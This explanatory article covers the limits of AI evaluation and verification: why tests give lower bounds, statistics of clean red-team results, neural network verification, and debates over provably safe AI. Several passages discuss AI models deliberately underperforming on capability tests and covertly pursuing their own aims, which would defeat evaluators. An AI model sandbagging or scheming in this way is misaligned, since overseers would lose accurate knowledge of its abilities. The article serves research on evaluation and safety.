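# Evidence and proof in judging what AI systems can do, and the limits of evaluation as they improve

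## What a test result can and cannot settle

AI evaluation is the planned collection of evidence about what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Most of it now concerns language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and answer a written prompt with text, computer code or commands to other software. These programs develop their abilities in training, often in ways the developers did not predict, rather than having them written in line by line. People therefore find out what a new model can do largely by trying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators rely on evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and that companies rely on them to decide whether it can take over a task.

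Broadly, an evaluation is any planned procedure that produces evidence about a system's capability or behaviour. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Evaluators have a null result when they look for a capability or a harm and do not find it.

A system's capability is what it can do when prompted, equipped and scored in a stated way. These conditions matter because the same model may fail a task when given a bare prompt but complete it with a calculator and a second try. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability as present when the model's average score, over stated ranges of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. It also separates latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can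 gain only through more training.

Elicitation means bringing out a system's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Further training blurs the line between latent and absent abilities, since a few hundred examples might uncover an ability or create it. Much of the work of elicitation goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a test always measures a combination of the model, its harness, the environment it acts in and the authority its user has given it.

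### Why a success and a failure count differently

A single correctly scored success proves that an AI system can do a task in the setting where it was tested, since the claim requires only that one way of getting the system to do it exists. No number of failures can prove that the system cannot do the task, because that would mean ruling out every prompt, every tool and every number of attempts, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

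Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can give lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability, they write, but there is no principled method for telling whether evaluators have drawn out the best a system can do. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built a better harness, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original score was far below what the model could do.

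Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluations may be informative about one kind of risk, misuse by people, because evaluators only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, not all of it. A team that can retrain the model, or use a copy without safety training, has a real advantage over amateurs, so its failure to elicit a dangerous ability is some evidence that amateurs will fail too. The advantage disappears if the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) leak. It also offers little reassurance about a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

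Before language models existed, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". His example was a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying each one once would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra argued that trying every input is the only way to be sure of the multiplier as long as one treats it as a black box. He proposed instead to use its structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must.

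The software writer Hillel Wayne describes the exceptions to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a programmer can test them all. A programmer can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that whatever holds for one member of a class holds for the rest, and test one member of each. Neither method is of much use with a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts and nobody knows how to sort them into classes within which the model must behave alike.

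### Proof, evidence and odds

A proof shows that a statement is true in every case it covers, given its assumptions. Wayne writes that a programmer never proves a program correct, only that it conforms to a specification, and the specification may be wrong. In Wayne's own example, the specification for a short list-searching function failed on a list of four items, which Wayne noticed only while checking the article for errors.

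Evidence is weaker than proof. It shifts belief by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. To update, one writes the prior belief as odds and multiplies by the ratio.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model can find a certain kind of security flaw. If the model has the ability, it will pass the test 90% of the time. If it lacks the ability, it will still pass 5% of the time, perhaps because the answer leaked into its training data or the grader made a mistake. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 4, so the evaluator should now be about 82% confident that the model has the ability. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, roughly 0.105, which lowers the probability from 20% to under 3%.

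If the same model gets the same null result with a poor harness, one that would bring out the ability only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The probability that the model has the ability then falls from 20% to about 16%.

A null result can be strong evidence that a system lacks a capability, but it is never proof. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it were there. Barnett and Thiergart's position is compatible with the arithmetic, but they object that evaluators seldom have good grounds for the 90% figure.

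### From a score to a claim about the world

People usually want to know something broader than a test result, such as whether a model is good at chemistry, whether it will handle a company's accounts correctly, or whether its successor will be dangerous. The result shows only how the model did on a particular test on a particular day, so each of these conclusions needs a separate inference.

A score is a count of answers that a scoring rule accepted. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that inferring an ability from a score requires a theory of what being capable at the task means. Most evaluators have such a theory but do not state it. When they report average accuracy, they adopt classical test theory, which dates from early twentieth-century work on human testing. This theory counts every question equally and treats an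 observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is a random error that averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability.

Item response theory, the basis of many adaptive school tests, treats ability as a hidden quantity. In its most common form, the chance of a correct answer to question i is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where θ is the test-taker's ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions.

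Jo and Wilson ran seven open-source models on eight tasks and analysed the results under four theories. Under the two just described, the same model usually came out best. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because the questions there were easier. The other two theories break performance down into separate skills. Estimated social reasoning was markedly higher under one of them, because its map of skills included world knowledge and the analysis could attribute some wrong answers to a lack of that knowledge.

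The assumption that errors are random is the weakest part of the borrowed theories. A tired student's slips may more or less cancel out, but a model's score shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the format, the sampling settings and the earlier conversation. The same few people usually write a benchmark's questions, with one wording each, so averaging over more questions may not remove the shift. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory. In a related report, AI 800-3, the US standards institute NIST applies an explicit statistical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions asked.

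Some practitioners see no need for any of this, because they use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and accept some looseness in exchange for speed. Others care only whether the score predicts what happens in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes but reply that the benchmarks still rest on assumptions, which do harm once someone reuses the score for a larger claim. The second objection seems stronger, because a buyer can do without a theory of accounting ability if the score reliably tracks the quality of the accounts, though somebody has to check that it does.

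Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions can be expected to do about as well on other questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so the test may overstate what the system can do on them. It may also understate it, since a person with time and good tools may get more out of the system than the test did. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this problem the "evaluation gap" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert synthesis advised by some thirty governments and international bodies. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes their conclusion that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The British government's AI Security Institute therefore wants evaluators who make claims about real-world impact to set out their justifications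 and uncertainties.

One success also does not show that a system is reliable because, as Zhu and Cai put it, a demonstration does not establish a frequency. Even a system that completes a job nine times in ten will, if its attempts are independent, complete eight in a row only 43% of the time. Single failures call for the same caution. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failed item as only an observation, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer can cause a failure. It counts a weakness only when there is a stable pattern across many similar items.

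The weakest inference is from today's system to the next. Developers have hoped that milder "precursor" abilities would appear before dangerous ones and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the gap between the two is wide enough, and evaluations are frequent enough, for a test to fall between them. The two might also appear together if something else, such as a better training method, produces both.

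### Whether testing from outside can be enough

Most evaluation is black-box, meaning the evaluator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. The main theoretical dispute in the field is whether this can ever be enough.

The argument that test results alone cannot establish what a system can do starts from two imaginary machines. One is a look-up table that holds only the right answers to the test questions, so it passes but has no ability outside the test. The other recognises test questions and sends them to a weak component, while a strong one handles everything else, so it fails despite being highly capable. Nobody thinks current models are either machine, but that judgement rests on assumptions about how models generalise, which do not come from the test results alone.

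*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on how well tests can estimate risk when conditions in use differ from those in testing, as when a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads is sold to someone who lives in snow. Suppose a condition occurs with probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in use, and two models behave identically except when it holds, in which case one is safe and the other harmful. The chance that m random tests never meet the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and if they never do, both models produce the same test record. Any estimate of the risk in use must then be badly off for at least one of them. The average error across the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where L is the difference in harm when the condition holds. For example, if the condition occurs once in 10,000 tests and in half of real use, and L is 1,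 then with 1,000 tests any method of estimation will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. The theorem concerns a worst case and does not show how many real models hide such a condition.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind made one claiming that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the reasoning is circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests of strategic awareness, so the results give only a lower bound on its ability. The reviewers add that where failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that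 no known method can do this by black-box testing alone. Finding a prompt that breaks a safeguard also does not reveal why it broke or which part of the model to repair, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

Defenders of testing want forecasts with accurate error ranges, which are all that most decisions rest on, and they mostly concede that testing gives no guarantees. Several groups have produced such forecasts. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated the demands of test questions on 18 scales. They used those ratings to predict success on individual new questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, better than methods without the scales. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probability of a bad answer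 among a batch of queries grows predictably with batch size. This let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

The most direct trial so far is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company took past conversations with its chatbot, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and counted the bad replies. For one release, its researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance; for other releases, they made predictions retrospectively. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of roughly 10. Replaying real conversations also partly answers Srivastava's objection, because conditions that are common in use become common in the test.

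This is good evidence that forecasting works for ordinary misbehaviour in everyday use, but not that it works for the cases critics care about most. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and one in a billion is 5,000 times rarer than that. The rate of misbehaviour in everyday chat is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker with a better harness could extract. A model that deliberately underperforms would make any forecast based on its test scores unreliable. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. Evaluators who rely on such an argument need separate evidence that the model is cooperating, for instance from its internals or from training it hard on the task to see whether its score jumps.

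## What can be proved about a neural network

Dijkstra's alternative to endless testing was to use the multiplier's structure instead of treating it as a black box. The developers of a neural network can try the same, because they have all of its weights and can write the network as one very long formula. Formal verification means proving that this formula has some property for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. A verifier is software that searches for such a proof or for an input that violates the property.

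### Bounding every neuron

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at a photograph it labels "cat" if making each pixel lighter or darker by up to a small amount ε never changes the label. There are far too many altered photographs to test, so a verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of single values.

These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and then usually applies the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

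Suppose a network has one neuron, whose output is relu(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.2]. The smallest possible difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.2, 0.5]. If the property is "the output stays below 0.55", this calculation proves it for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. In a larger network the verifier repeats the calculation layer by layer. The photograph passes if the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label.

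Calculating each neuron's range separately can make the output range too wide when neurons share inputs. Suppose two neurons both compute relu(x) and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. If x lies in [−1, 1], each neuron has the range [0, 1], and subtracting one range from the other gives [−1, 1]. That range contains the true answer but is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1. The calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. Almost all neurons in a real network share inputs, so this extra width can build up with every layer.

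One remedy is to keep track of what the neurons share. Many verifiers use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as all the points reachable from a centre point by moving any amount between −1 and 1 along each of a set of directions. Subtracting one neuron from another cancels the movement they share. If x lay in [0.4, 0.6], where the ReLU is a straight line, a zonotope would give exactly 0. Over [−1, 1] the ReLU bends, so the verifier encloses it in a straight band that extends 0.25 above and below the line 0.5x + 0.25. The 0.5x terms cancel but the two errors remain, so the output range is [−0.5, 0.5], half as wide as before.

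The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. Both neurons output x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so their difference is 0 in either case. Splitting gives an exact answer, but each neuron with a bend can double the number of cases, so n of them may produce 2ⁿ. The best current verifiers compute bounds first and split only the parts of the problem that the bounds don't settle.

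### What verifiers can now settle

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Earlier special-purpose tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The paper's method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a trial solution break the ReLU rule at some neurons, repairs these violations one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

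Katz and colleagues tried their proof method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and uses the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the advice will always be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. These are among the most useful statements anyone has proved about a neural network. The proofs were possible because a few numbers describe the whole situation.

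Verifiers have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen of them on 3,373 main-track problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Some of the original ACAS Xu problems had taken days or never finished. α,β-CROWN settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each.

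| Problem set | Network | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Correct advice over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Certified training | Image classifiers that developers trained to be easy to verify | Same label after changes of up to 1, 2 or 8 brightness steps out of 255 | 38 of 60 |
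| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | Same label after changes of up to 1 step out of 255 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks do. The transformers in the competition were already simplified, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%. The benchmark also excluded the easy cases, so 123 of 200 somewhat understates what is possible.

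A network's accuracy can also be much higher than the share of images on which it can be proved correct and stable. One of the classifiers in the certified training set labels 85% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60% of them both correct and stable against changes of two brightness steps. A network of the same design labeled 58% correctly, and 35% were provably correct and stable against changes of eight steps.

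Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one entrant, Agate, and one from the winner. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT marked all 200 properties as proved. That may be right, but the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a verifier that approved everything would also have scored 200. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers do not use it. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each verifier to output a proof that separate software can check.

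Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answer. AI is therefore already making verifiers easier to build, though it does not remove the exponential worst case.

### Why language models are harder

A small change to a photograph is easy to define, but language models take sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a verifier can avoid trying them all only if the inputs follow a compact rule, such as a grammar.

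Language models also feed each token they write back in as input, and bounds tend to loosen over repeated steps. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) includes a test of ordinary networks in which the output range at each time step becomes the input range for the next. The zonotope bounds stayed usable for 33 steps in networks with three layers, but with eight layers their median size passed a million after eleven steps.

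Researchers have responded by proving narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds on how attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, behaves in single early layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each bound covers one component, for inputs close to a particular input, and doesn't establish what the model will write.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes a single prompt and bounds the probability that the answer obeys a rule. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree in which each branch has a known probability. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished branch by a token and checks each finished answer against the rule. Suppose the finished answers that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.70 and those that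 break it 0.05. The remaining 0.25 belongs to unfinished answers, which may obey or break the rule, so the true probability of obeying lies between 0.70 and 0.95. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and they tighten as it continues.

This method only requires running the model, so it works on models of realistic size. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for prompts whose chance of producing a leaked private detail, insecure code or toxic text was above a chosen threshold. They certified up to 7.6 times as many such prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The certainty applies only to individual prompts, so they draw a sample to make claims about prompts in general, and the result is again a statistical estimate.

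### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Another approach is to find out how a particular network works and base the proof on that. The study of what goes on inside trained networks is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on 151 very small one-layer transformers whose task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each model over all possible inputs.

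There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such inputs, so here one can run the network on all of them. This is a valid proof, and it gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. But the proof is very long, measured by the arithmetic needed to check it.

Gross and colleagues then examined the models' internals and found that they give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. Because of the network's structure, a model that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on the full sequence. These simpler sequences keep the same largest and last numbers and have at most one other value. A proof that checks only them needs about four million times less arithmetic. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the models work and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

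| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Rely on the full explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The models in all three rows are equally accurate, but the guarantees get weaker. Among proofs of similar length, those based on explanations that matched the network more closely gave stronger guarantees.

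The main obstacle was noise, the errors left over because an explanation never accounts for everything in the weights. A proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst way. When the researchers approximated each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. If so, the problem will last, and they suggest settling for arguments about the typical case.

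Later work has extended the idea without removing the obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned a kind of abstract algebra, and its own explanation yields tighter bounds than earlier ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses a different bottleneck, the need for people to write each proof by hand. It gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that describes the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of separate features.

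In this recipe, the error at each layer is at most K times the error at the layer before, plus any error the new layer adds. K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 at every layer, an error in one layer could be 59,049 times as large ten layers later. The experiments used small models that write children's stories, the main one with 33 million parameters. The bounds were informative for one type of layer taken alone, but not for the whole model.

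*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound that takes little computation to check. For now, this seems a better use for them than certifying models.

### The specification problem

Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a language model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon, because a verifier also needs an exact rule for which outputs are acceptable. Whether a text helps someone make a weapon depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and whether the chemistry works. For example, a paragraph that is useless to a beginner might supply a step that a chemist was missing.

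Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", and their guarantees are relative to the automatic check they adopt. A developer could likewise prove that a model rarely writes text that a particular classifier flags as dangerous. Every mistake the classifier makes would carry over to the theorem. The theorem would also not cover a user who spread a dangerous request over several innocent-looking questions.

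One problem set in the competition is a small example of this gap. It tests classifiers that should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, or is asking for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier sorts the lists. To represent every way of asking the question, the benchmark uses the smallest box around the lists for a set of generated paraphrases. The winner settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662. But a point in the box may not match any real sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it, so even a flawless proof about the box is only indirect evidence of how the classifier handles the question.

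Proving that a model cannot do something is even harder, because the proof would have to cover every prompt, harness and number of attempts. It would also apply to only one set of weights, so it would not cover the model after retraining.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers nevertheless want proof, or something close to it, to be the standard for powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute, or it may be a bound on the probability of harm. The paper argues that society already demands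 high standards of critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety.

This answers part of the specification problem, since the rule can now refer to consequences in the world and not just to text, but the world model is now the difficult part. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with the rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that advocates mostly ignore them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the biology that such proofs would need to a thousand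 years of progress in the field.

In reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro accepts most of the specific points but draws a different conclusion. Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. He also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. He argues that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists, and that engineers should design systems so that the proof is short enough to find.

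The first half of this reply has held up, given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. But the appeal to Gödel does not answer Dickson's objection. Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from the axioms, and Dickson doubts that anyone can write axioms that describe a laboratory or a city accurately enough. Better theorem provers do not provide the missing facts about biology.

Advocates have a stronger case when the target is narrower. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes training a network to add numbers, automatically extracting the method it had learned as a short Python program, and proving that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about ordinary code with an exact specification. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a theorem that a language model has written without anyone understanding the model. The speaker calls this a toy example but would still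 ban building general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as selling drugs without them is illegal.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but objects to offering it as a replacement for generally capable AI, because developers who built only systems they could verify would lose out to those who did not. A law of the kind the other speaker wants is meant to change those incentives, but it would still need regulators to accept some world model as good enough.

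Chip design suggests how far proof might reach in practice. According to one commenter on Dickson's post, engineers prove parts of a chip design correct, and one team needed 7.5 hours of computing to verify a division circuit. Engineers still run large numbers of randomised tests on the chip as a whole.

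## How much a clean test result is worth

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, evaluators have to sample its behaviour. The most reassuring sample is one with no failures. Statisticians worked out decades ago what such a result implies, and several papers from 2026 apply the same mathematics to language models.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it could meet, and an evaluator draws n of those cases independently at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n for large n. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174.

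James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only a complication rate above about 6%.

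The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test run in twenty would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating those beliefs openly, partly because different ways of representing ignorance give conflicting results. After 520 clean tests, two standard "ignorant" starting points lead to expected failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10%. The paper also warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a buyer who compared two systems by their upper limits would always prefer the one with more clean tests, even with good reason to think the other was safer.

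### When the target is one failure in a billion

The rule becomes discouraging when failures must be extremely rare. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much a long failure-free test supports such a claim. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and that the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s), so there is an even chance of lasting another t hours. An even chance of lasting another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who wants to claim a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less believed that claim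 before the test.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing it on one machine would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing it on 10,000 machines at once would still take 114 years.

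Other evidence adds less than one might hope. If a development method has produced a good system n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Engineers also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for every team, so the versions tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can confirm independence at these failure rates.

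In a later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, which shifts doubt to the software that runs the tests and to whatever decides whether an answer is right.

A developer can put a million prompts to a language model, and a clean result would put an upper limit of three in a million on the failure rate. But if the judge (the person or model that scores the answers) recognises only half of all failures, the limit doubles to six in a million. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of prompts can put a limit on how often it happens.

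### Weighing a clean result against a failure

Evaluators need the likelihood ratio, not just an upper limit, to judge how far to change their minds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this ratio for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find harmful behaviour. Kaur works at the security firm APIsec, which is some reason to check the figures, but recalculation confirms the main ones.

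Let p_u be the rate at which an unacceptably risky model gives harmful answers, and p_s the rate for an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio of n clean answers, comparing the risky model with the safe one, is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. An evaluator who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%. The same clean result is therefore nearly worthless for a rare harm, even though it is strong evidence about a common one.

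The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. To cut the odds of a given rate against half that rate by a factor of ten, an evaluator needs 458 clean answers if the given rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. With that many, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the given rate is below about one in 72,000. That maximum looks low for a large developer, but raising it tenfold would only extend this limit to about one in 720,000.

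Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, it is stronger when the higher rate is above 0.133%. The table shows how an evaluator who starts at 50% should update.

| Harm rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
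| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first two rows, one failure also makes the higher rate less likely, because a model with that rate would probably have failed more often. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520. When the higher rate is above about 0.27%, Kaur is therefore comparing two reassuring results, so the claim is less surprising than it sounds. A clean result is more reassuring than a single failure is alarming only when that rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

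A clean result is also unlikely at the higher failure rates. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, the "acceptable" rate, would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproduced failure almost settles it, as Kaur acknowledges.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Skilled red teams usually adapt each attack to the model's last reply instead of working through a fixed list of prompts, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign draws out harm from the riskier model and q₀ the chance for the safer one. The likelihood ratio of a campaign that finds nothing is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

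Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. One failed campaign then has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. An evaluator using a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to match it in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. Now suppose q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%, perhaps because the judge flags many harmless answers. The ratio is then 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and even five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one in the first case.

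These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured both rates for a published method. But they show why attack success, the share of attacks that work, is a poor guide to how much a null result is worth. Attack success corresponds only to q₁, but the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀.

Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. If the known model resembles the one under test, that rate would supply the figure that Barnett and Thiergart said evaluators seldom have good grounds for. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

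### Are the test suites big enough?

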